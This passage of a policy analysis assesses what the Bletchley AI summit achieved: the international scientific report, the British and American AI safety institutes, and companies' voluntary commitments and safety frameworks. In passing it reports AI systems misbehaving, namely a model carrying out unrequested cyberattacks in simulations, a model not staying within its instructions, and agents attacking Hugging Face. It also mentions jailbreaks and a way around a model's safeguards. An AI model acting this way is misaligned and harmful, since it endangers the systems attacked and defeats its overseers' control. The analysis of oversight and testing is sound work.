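The mandate for an international scientific report is more clearly connected to the summit. Ministers from all 28 countries, including China, agreed to it at their meeting on the second day. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat in the British government would support them. The model was the IPCC, the international panel that assesses research on climate change. Yoshua Bengio would chair the work. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the MPs that the government had got to know Bengio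 through the advisory board of Hogarth's taskforce, so the choice of chair also depended on the taskforce.

Someone would probably have set up an international panel on AI eventually. Von der Leyen had called for one in September, and the UN had its advisory body. But other institutions might not have moved as quickly as the Bletchley organisers, who set the next summit only six months away because they feared a slower process would be out of date before it finished. They chose Bengio partly because he was willing to have a report ready by then. Without Bletchley, a comparable report would probably have come out at least a year later, and might well have focused less on extreme risks.

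### Seoul, Paris and India

Clifford counted the two further summits among Bletchley's achievements, because governments would have to return to the subject after six and twelve months. When an MP asked whether those summits would also be about safety, Clifford replied that this was up to the hosts, but that South Korea and France had agreed to host on the basis that each would be "the AI safety summit".

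South Korea largely kept to that plan. At Seoul in May 2024, Bengio's panel had an interim report ready and sixteen companies made the safety pledges. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* lists three aims for the series: to strengthen the science of frontier risk, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to build cooperation on cross-border risks. The Seoul summit advanced all three. Bletchley deserves much of the credit for the meeting itself, since without it South Korea would have had little reason to hold a summit on this subject then.

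The Paris meeting of February 2025, renamed the AI Action Summit, largely dropped the subject of safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, calls the change radical and quotes US Vice President JD Vance telling delegates, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Vance objected to excessive regulation. Britain refused to sign the closing declaration because of concerns about national security and global governance, according to the BBC. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence that it had given up on the risks discussed at Bletchley, though it had clearly stopped leading the summits.

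India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Much of it concerned what AI could do for health care, education and farming. Sunak's keynote speech, as summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak*, was upbeat about India as a model for adopting AI quickly and called for the summits to continue. He told Smith that he was "relatively relaxed" about each summit having a different theme, though he has an obvious interest in seeing the series as a success. The summits have continued, but they were a regular occasion for governments to negotiate about catastrophic risk only from November 2023 until some point between Seoul and Paris.

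### Why the subject changed

Trump's return to office is the most obvious explanation. It accounts well for Vance's speech and the American refusal to sign, but not for the new name or programme. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit opened, and France can't have designed a gathering of that size in that time.

Britain had also begun to change course before the American election. Labour won power in July 2024, and by September AEI's *The UK’s AI Policy Pivot* (2024) was asking whether the new government was stepping back from AI safety in favour of using AI at home. The New Statesman describes a cabinet meeting that November at which ministers agreed on their commitment to AI. The guest speaker was Hassabis, who had helped to alarm Sunak eighteen months earlier. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* later linked the renaming of Britain's institute to American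 policy, but the government already had domestic reasons to talk about growth.

Sunak thinks safety could have kept support across the political spectrum if it had stayed close to national security. He blames people who used it to pursue social and economic causes, and thinks the EU's long AI Act made others suspect that safety was a cover for regulation. His explanation about the AI Act is plausible, given what Vance said about regulation, but his explanation about the broader agenda fits badly with Clifford's evidence. Clifford told the MPs that bias was a safety risk and that staff had demonstrated it at Bletchley, with a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class. So the agenda was already fairly broad in 2023, and the United States and China still signed the declaration.

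A simpler explanation is that nothing obliged later hosts to keep the summits' original subject. France wanted investment and India wanted the benefits of AI to reach poorer countries, and each planned its summit accordingly. This explains the change of programme better than Trump's election does. It also points to a weakness in the original design, since the British organisers got later hosts to accept a title but not a fixed agenda. If a fixed agenda had been required, France might have kept some negotiations about extreme risks on the main programme, or it might have declined to host.

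Governments may also have become less frightened. In 2023, Clifford said the summit was taking place in the calm before much more powerful models arrived in 2024. Those models came, and no catastrophe followed. Whittlestone, writing after Paris, expected that a startling new capability or a serious failure might revive political interest. Sunak and Smith thought this had happened by May 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model extremely good at finding software flaws. If political attention mostly follows what the latest models can do, Bletchley benefited from the attention that followed ChatGPT and could not have sustained it for long.

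### The report after Paris

The scientific report continued after the summits shifted away from safety. Bengio's panel published its first full edition in January 2025 and another in February 2026, the month of the India summit. The report's mandate probably helped, because it ruled out new research and policy recommendations and so left little to object to for a government that had lost interest in AI safety. A report also doesn't need signatures, so governments can't make news by refusing to sign it, as some did with the Paris declaration. It can go ahead if enough experts are willing to write it and somebody pays for the secretariat.

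It is hard to see how the 2026 edition of the report would exist without the Bletchley summit, but the summit deserves only part of the credit. The ministers had asked for a report in time for the next summit, and the later editions required further decisions by Bengio, his colleagues and the governments that kept supporting them. Sunak says the Labour government kept some of the officials who had organised Bletchley, which may be one reason the work continued.

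The report's survival doesn't show that it has had influence, because an annual report that ministers welcome and then ignore would look much the same from outside as one that slowly changes their views. Like the extinction statement, it proposes nothing that a law could copy, and an official who learned something from it may never mention it. Better evidence would be a regulator who changed a testing requirement after reading it, or a government that cited it when dropping its opposition to a safety measure.

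### The US–China talks of 2026

Sunak and Smith recorded their conversation just before Donald Trump's trip to China in May 2026, when the US and Chinese governments were expected to discuss AI. Sunak said he hoped that Bletchley's approach had "aged well", since people again thought China should be part of the conversation. He was drawing a parallel and offered no evidence that the summit had led to the talks.

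The Bletchley Declaration could have contributed modestly to the later talks between the United States and China. It showed that both governments could sign the same text about AI risk, and officials who met at Bletchley may have stayed in touch. But Mythos had just given both countries a much more immediate reason to talk, and the Trump administration had rejected most of the Biden administration's work on AI safety. A link would be more credible if negotiators had taken wording from the declaration, or if an American or Chinese official who worked on both the declaration and the talks had described a connection.

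## The government AI safety institutes

The institute that Britain launched at Bletchley grew out of a taskforce that ministers had promised before either open letter appeared, so neither letter can have given them the idea. But the letters could have changed the taskforce's purpose, which shifted a great deal between March and November 2023.

### What the dates rule out

The claim that the pause letter gave ministers the idea of a taskforce fails a hoop test, because they had already promised one. In a review of its foreign and security policy, the UK government promised a joint taskforce with industry on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates the review to 13 March 2023, nine days before the date on the letter and one day before OpenAI released GPT-4. Ministers cited ChatGPT and Google's planned chatbot, Bard, as reasons for the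 taskforce. They wanted it to advance Britain's "sovereign capability" in these models and recommend investments that would benefit society and the economy. The review's passage about the taskforce doesn't mention safety.

By 24 April, when ministers gave the taskforce £100 million, they had added safety to its description. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* calls Britain a future "global standard bearer for AI safety", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability. She presented these mainly as a way to make businesses and the public trust AI enough to use it. The money was for computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

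By June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quotes Sunak on building British leadership in AI safety and Hogarth on preparing for the summit. Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, as they told the UK Parliament. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, with a larger mission and a longer-term footing.

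The letters may therefore have helped to redirect the taskforce, but they didn't create it. The government's safety language in April is weak evidence that the pause letter had influence, since a government that wants people to adopt a technology will call it safe anyway. Most of the change came between late April and June, when Hinton left Google, three company heads met Sunak, and the extinction statement came out. The dates don't show how much each event contributed. Ministers could act on any of these warnings easily, because they already had a taskforce and £100 million to redirect.

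Dates are weaker evidence about the origins of the American institute. The institute and Biden's executive order both came months after the letters, so the claim that the letters contributed passes the hoop test. The same would be true of almost anything else that happened that spring. The summit came too late to inspire the order, but Britain's plans could have inspired the institute, since officials from the two countries were in close contact by then. An American memo from the summer of 2023 proposing an institute would be strong evidence against a British origin.

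### What the institutes do

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, who then led the British institute, describes how the institute tests a model. It first runs automated tests with hundreds of questions to gauge the model's abilities quickly. Specialists then "red-team" the model by trying to get dangerous help from it. In "uplift" studies, which resemble randomised trials, people such as novices or computer science students use the model while researchers measure whether it makes them better at potentially harmful tasks. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act without supervision, effects on society, and how well a model's safeguards hold.

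Private groups such as METR and Apollo Research do some of this work too, and would have done so without any government institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* makes the best argument that the institutes add something, pointing out that testing for threats to national security requires very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. A private tester can find out whether a model answers questions about pathogens, but may not be able to tell how useful the answers would be to someone building a weapon.

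Companies give the institutes access to their models by agreement. Nine companies accepted testing in principle at Bletchley, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the 2024 agreements as giving access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". It adds that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't cover some frontier developers.

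The British institute grew quickly. Hogarth writes in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that when he arrived in June 2023, the whole department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested at least one frontier model before its release. Later that year it reported funding of £66 million a year and said it could mobilise more than £15 million in research grants. It tested 16 models in its first year. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* (summer 2026) puts the total number of models tested at more than 30.

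The institute also gave away Inspect, its testing software, in May 2024, and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. According to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some leading developers use it. The institute also published the results of an April 2024 exercise in which basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on widely available models. In September 2026 it published a study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that in simulations the model carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, much more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

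CAISI, the American institute, is far smaller. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The totals don't show which institute has done more testing, because the British figure counts models and several evaluations can concern the same model. Neither figure measures how thorough the tests were.

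Other governments copied the idea. By November 2024 Britain and nine partners, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, had formed an international network of institutes. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own, according to CEPA. The British and American institutes have run several joint tests under an April 2024 agreement. The spread of institutes is good evidence that the first ones influenced other governments, but weak evidence that they made AI safer. CEPA warns that companies could face overlapping and inconsistent tests.

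### When a test changed something

A test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. The best example is the British institute's testing of GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them.

The institute probably caused at least one fix, because OpenAI's own testers might have found some of these twelve flaws without it but are unlikely to have found them all. If they had an 80% chance of finding each flaw independently, they had only about a 7% chance of finding all twelve. The true chance is probably higher, since a team that is good at finding one kind of flaw will find similar ones. It is much less certain that a fix prevented any harm. Somebody would have had to discover the flaw and have the skill and materials to use the answers,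 and other flaws may have remained. CEPA is a secondary source whose article praises the institute, so "would have allowed users to develop biological weapons" may overstate what the testers found.

The institutes deserve less credit in other cases that look similar. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, along with the more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both from everyone (Newsday, 2026). The department acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model look for software flaws. Anthropic then added a classifier that screens requests. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often.

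This was a documented fix after government action, but a company's researchers, not CAISI, found the problem. CAISI staff later tested the old and new safeguards, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* says they did so before the department lifted the restrictions, which had lasted 18 days. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's clearest effect may have been to get a model back on sale sooner by giving officials a technical opinion they could trust.

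Late that same month, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI temporarily limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. Newsday doesn't report that a CAISI test prompted the request. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, Astra 6.1, and said its own tests had shown that the model didn't reliably stay within its instructions. The British study of GPT-6 Astra came out on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, but that study was about a model already on the market.

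It is hard to find a public case in which an institute's test delayed a release or changed a company's risk rating. This should only slightly lower confidence that such cases exist, since there could have been several without outsiders knowing. Ilott and Leung say the British institute can't publish all its results because many are sensitive. Companies also have little reason to announce that a government found their model more dangerous than they had thought.

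### Testing that depends on goodwill

In May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, published *Safety first?*, a blunt criticism of the British institute. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the British institute the early access it asked for to their latest models. Even when a company cooperated, testers usually just sent prompts to the model through an online connection and couldn't inspect its training data. A company could also change a model after the test, so the version people used might not be the one the government had examined.

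The Ada Lovelace Institute objected mainly that the British institute had no power to block a model's release or set conditions on it. It compared this to testing new drugs against standards chosen by the manufacturer, with a regulator who couldn't refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to give the British institute and other regulators legal powers to demand access and to keep dangerous models off the market.

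The institute doesn't seem to have answered this criticism directly, but its leaders addressed parts of it. Hogarth wrote a few days later that leading companies had shown "real engagement" with testing before release. He mentioned only one model that his staff had tested before its release, so his account was compatible with the criticism. In November, Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute. They also said that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe. In their view, the tests are meant to help governments decide whether to intervene. They welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they said would help give it the power and independence it needed.

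Access has since improved. CEPA reports recent agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and says the Ada Lovelace Institute itself has called the safety institute's work "world-leading". So the worry that voluntary access would fail was too pessimistic, at least for the first two years.

The objection about power still holds, because in the summer of 2026 the British institute could not impose a decision on any company. Companies have good reasons to cooperate when testers find flaws that engineers can fix quietly before launch. They have much less reason if a test might stop a valuable release, and no public case shows what would happen then. The closest case is the dispute over Fable 5, in which Anthropic disagreed with the government's decision. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, an unnamed lawyer asked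 why a developer would volunteer a model for testing if it thought the government might act aggressively on inaccurate results. The same worry would apply to a British institute with power to block releases, although companies' willingness would matter less if the law required them to provide access.

### The American institute under Trump

The institute kept testing models after Biden's order ended. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed "safety" from its name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that covered testing before release. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.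 CAISI then had agreements with five leading American developers, up from two under Biden.

Even then, the institute's future was not secure. The White House had already removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, only days into the job. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading role in testing to other agencies. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had refused to sign on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, objected.

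The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells security officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing. Officials had to consult the head of NIST, but the order gives CAISI no role by name.

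Later in June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. They also had it take down the announcement of the May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI could still test models internally. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

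The new arrangement is hard to assess because the public can't see it. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House withheld the document, the measures it would use and when companies would start. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

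By November CAISI had been renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The director appointed in the spring had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the center as well. AP reports, citing two former officials, that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics affect the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

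The American office and much of its testing survived a change of president, but its public reporting didn't. A secret assessment can still lead officials to press a company for a fix, but customers, researchers and foreign governments can't use it, and outsiders can't check whether officials acted on it. Anyone who counted the institute's survival in 2025 as lasting success would have had to lower their estimate of its effect within eighteen months.

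### Mythos or the institute

The US government's new interest in testing could be a late result of setting up an institute in 2023. It could instead be a response to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials since early April.

The timing suggests that Mythos prompted the order. Trump issued no order asking for early access to models in the first fifteen months of his second term, even though an institute existed. He signed one within two months of the Mythos announcement. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports that officials are understood to have drawn up the order because they were concerned about the cyber risks of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after the order, so those attacks can't explain it, though they may have added urgency when officials finished the framework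 in August.

The order's contents also suggest that it was a response to Mythos rather than a result of CAISI's work. Its tests cover only hacking, and security agencies run them. If CAISI's work had created the demand, the order would probably have given CAISI a larger role and covered biological weapons, which CAISI also tests for.

Some interest in testing came before Mythos. NIST says the renegotiated agreements reflect the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, so Trump officials had already found a use for the institute. Talks with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may also have begun before April, in which case Mythos can at most have sped them up. As a rough guess, the chance of a federal order on early access in 2026 would have been 80% with Mythos but no institute, and perhaps 20% with an institute but no Mythos or similar shock.

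Having an institute mattered more once the alarm had started. CAISI already had staff who could test Fable 5's safeguards, and without them officials might have taken longer than 18 days to lift the restrictions, or lifted them with less evidence. Companies were also used to giving a government office early access to their models, which probably made a voluntary scheme easier to propose. CAISI had allies by then too, and shortly after Trump signed the order, OpenAI asked for it to have more money and responsibility. However, a company may defend a familiar civilian tester partly because it fears a less predictable one at the NSA.

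Britain offers a clearer example of what an existing institute can do. CEPA reports that the British institute was the only non-American body Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Mythos, and that within a week it had published a warning about the model's ability to hack into critical infrastructure. A government that started hiring in April 2026 could not have produced an assessment that quickly. The institute didn't keep Mythos off the market, since Anthropic had already decided not to release it, but it gave other governments an assessment that came from neither Anthropic nor a classified American test.

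### Why the British institute lasted

The Conservatives created the British institute, and it kept its funding after Labour won power in July 2024. It reported a budget of £66 million that autumn, and AP's comparison implies a similar budget, roughly $80 million, in late 2026. Unlike CAISI, the institute still publishes its findings.

Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because it had early political support, freedom to operate, enough money and very good staff. CAISI, its American counterpart, had far less money and rivals in the security agencies. Trump's aides also associated it with Biden and, through the director they dismissed, with Anthropic, a company they were feuding with. Any of these factors could explain why the two institutes fared differently, and two countries are too few to show which mattered most. The British institute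 has also not yet faced a government that disliked it, so nobody knows how it would fare under one. Labour wanted growth from AI but had no quarrel with the institute, whereas Trump came to office promising to undo his predecessor's AI policy.

The British institute's access to American models is less secure than its budget. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that applied to all foreign nationals. When the department lifted them, Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 only for approved organisations based in the United States. Bradley calls the institute's partnership with the American government "very robust", but a similar restriction on a future model could prevent British testers from using it even if the developer wanted their help.

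## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

The institutes can test new models mainly because companies let them. Seven American companies had promised outside testing in July 2023, before either institute existed, as part of eight commitments to the White House. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The leading developers now do much of what they promised, but they might have done most of it without the commitments.

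### What the companies promised

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) contains the full text of the July commitments. Companies promised to have staff and outside experts red-team their models for bias, the ability to help with weapons or hacking, and the ability to copy themselves. They also promised to share information about dangers with each other and with governments, and to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each major new model. The last two commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

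In July 2023, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). A company whose models never surpassed GPT-4 therefore had no obligations under them. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

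Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed a larger gap. Companies didn't say how test results would affect their decisions to release a model, so a company could find a danger, report it, release the model anyway and still have kept its commitments.

The Seoul commitments partly filled that gap, because companies agreed to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. In the text that AGORA reproduces, they also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give public reasons if they changed their approach. But each company decides where its own thresholds lie and whether its safeguards are good enough. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from May 2024, discusses this weakness. Companies that signed both the Seoul and White House commitments made many of the same promises twice,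 because the Seoul signatories reaffirmed the White House practices almost word for word.

Neither set of commitments carried a penalty for violations or made anyone responsible for checking compliance. A company that broke its commitments mainly risked embarrassment, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act on a broken public promise.

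### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

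The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 71% | 14% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 100% | 25% |
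| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 67% | 0% |

The overall average is somewhat inflated. Only eight of the companies make models that produce sound or images, and the others received full credit on the four indicators for marking such content because they had none to mark. Leaving out those indicators lowers the average to about 47%.

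The figure for model weights is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets full marks in their table but is listed in their text among eleven companies that scored zero. Under either figure, the companies published very little about how they protect their model weights.

Some points were easier to earn than others. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum on safety practices, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the American institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of danger on the White House's list. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements with the institute.

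### What a missing document can show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company did what it promised. The company may still have done it, and how much a zero should lower confidence that it did depends on the practice.

Companies that offer rewards for reporting flaws have good reason to publicise them, because nobody will claim a reward they haven't heard of. If half of all companies offer such rewards, and a search would find 95% of those that do, then finding nothing lowers the chance that a company offers them from 50% to about 5%. Companies have less reason to publicise an insider-threat programme, because describing it could help someone steal model weights. If half of all companies have such a programme, but a search would find only 40% of those that do, then finding nothing lowers the chance from 50% to only about 38%. A score of zero for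 protecting model weights is therefore much weaker evidence of neglect than a zero for rewards.

Public reporting is the exception, because companies promised to publish. A company that released a covered model without publishing any safety test results broke its commitment, unless it judged the results too dangerous to disclose, which the text allowed. Showing a breach still requires checking that the model was covered. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, but some of the July signatories' flagships may never have surpassed the 2023 frontier, so they may not have been covered.

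A point doesn't prove much either. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, although its encryption prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Asking the companies directly would avoid some of these problems, but would rely on their assessments of themselves. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review questioned the seven July signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public. The two methods have different weaknesses but gave similar results, so the broad pattern is probably right.

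### What the Seoul frameworks contain

It is much easier to check whether a company published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a private testing group, names six companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments and have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the sixteen original signatories, ten have published a framework and four haven't. The other two are IBM, which only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose document covers AI that runs on its devices. Nvidia and the start-up Magic have also published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve.

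The Seoul summit didn't prompt all twelve frameworks. At the time, the UK government said that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Anthropic had published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit and possibly in preparation for it.

There is much stronger evidence that the Seoul summit led Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to publish their frameworks. All three published in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline set in Seoul arrived. A company choosing a date at random between the two summits would have had about a 4% chance of picking one of those ten days. Upcoming European rules might have led some of them to publish eventually even without the deadline, but the deadline almost certainly determined the date.

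*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the twelve documents commit companies to do. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most said they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* describes how a watchdog group graded companies separately and also ranked Anthropic first, with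 a B-.

Aviation and nuclear power set a demanding standard, since both had decades of accidents to learn from. The person who led the work on the benchmark also co-wrote the study that uses it, so a different team might have chosen easier criteria. Competitors' promises are a better guide to what companies could manage now. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

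Wang and colleagues scored companies on evidence of what they do, while Stelling and colleagues scored what companies say they will do. A company's framework score therefore doesn't show whether the company follows its framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that even many employees can't tell whether their company does. They propose that independent reviewers check, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have agreed to this.

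In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its own safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The lapses were small, but someone at the company had to compare its conduct with the policy to find them.

### Which practices were new at OpenAI

None of these scores measures whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues' automated searches covered each company's actions since the start of 2023, so a company could earn points for things it did before making any commitment. Lawyers noted the overlap at the time. Many AI companies already did red-teaming, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), and Proskauer's *Busy Week in AI* (2023) describes the commitments as reflecting current practice. Slaughter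 and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* reports the same complaint from sceptics.

OpenAI is a useful test because it scored highest and its earlier practices are fairly well known.

| Promised practice | Before 21 July 2023 | Afterwards | Other reasons for doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | More than 50 experts tested GPT-4, and a separate group checked whether it could copy itself | Agreement with the American institute in August 2024 | Requests from governments |
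| Information sharing | No formal body with its rivals | Frontier Model Forum, launched on 26 July 2023 | A shared voice for the industry |
| Protecting weights | Little public detail | Some published security measures | The weights are valuable property |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Rewards from April 2023 for security flaws, but not for unsafe answers | Full marks by the end of 2024 | Customers want secure products |
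| Marking images | A visible mark on DALL-E 2 images | Data on an image's origin in the file, from February 2024 | Elections, an industry standard, coming EU rules |
| Public reports | A detailed report on GPT-4 in March 2023 | Further reports | Customers, researchers, later law |

The remaining two commitments, on societal risks and great challenges, are too vague to tell when OpenAI started meeting them. OpenAI had worked on both for years and would very likely have continued without the commitments.

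Outside testing, rewards and public reports all began before the commitments. The Frontier Model Forum is the best candidate for something new. Ee and O'Brien note that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the White House announcement. An industry body takes longer than that to set up, so the companies must have been planning it while they negotiated with the White House. The negotiations may have prompted the forum, or the companies may have promised to join a forum because they were already setting one up.

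A list like this can miss practices that would have stopped without the commitments. As competition grew, OpenAI might have published shorter reports or brought in fewer outside testers, and a promise to the president could have prevented that. The scores show little sign of such an effect, since by the end of 2024 OpenAI had lost points for not properly reporting its flagship model's limitations. As a rough guess, the White House commitments noticeably advanced one or two of the eight practices at OpenAI by the end of 2024. The number could be higher at a company that had done less beforehand.

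### Companies that signed later or not at all

Comparing signatories with companies that didn't sign could show what difference the commitments made. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, but they compared companies that signed at different times. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, those that signed that September averaged 45%, and Apple, which signed in 2024, scored 13%.

The White House approached the leading developers first, and they already did more safety work than a company like Salesforce, which mostly sells business software. Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains the gap in scores better than the extra time under the commitments does, since both of the 2023 groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence. If the July group would already have scored 55% in June 2023, it improved by only 14 points, and some of that would have happened without any commitments.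 Nobody scored the companies in June 2023, so the group's actual improvement is unknown.

Signing doesn't reliably predict whether a developer publishes a framework, either. Zhipu signed at Seoul but published no framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which didn't sign, published a detailed one in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also reports that DeepSeek, another non-signatory, has tested its models for hacking and self-replication but hasn't published the results.

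These Chinese developers are a poor comparison group, though. Chinese rules already required safety assessments before release, and in December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other companies had signed a Chinese set of commitments that included red-teaming. The Shanghai framework has the same basic structure as the Western ones, so its writers may have learned from companies that signed the Seoul commitments. If so, comparing the two groups would understate the commitments' effect.

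Selection bias is the most serious problem. Companies choose whether to sign, and signing is easiest for those that already do what the commitments require. Signatories would therefore probably look better than other companies even if signing changed nothing.

### Promises that loosened

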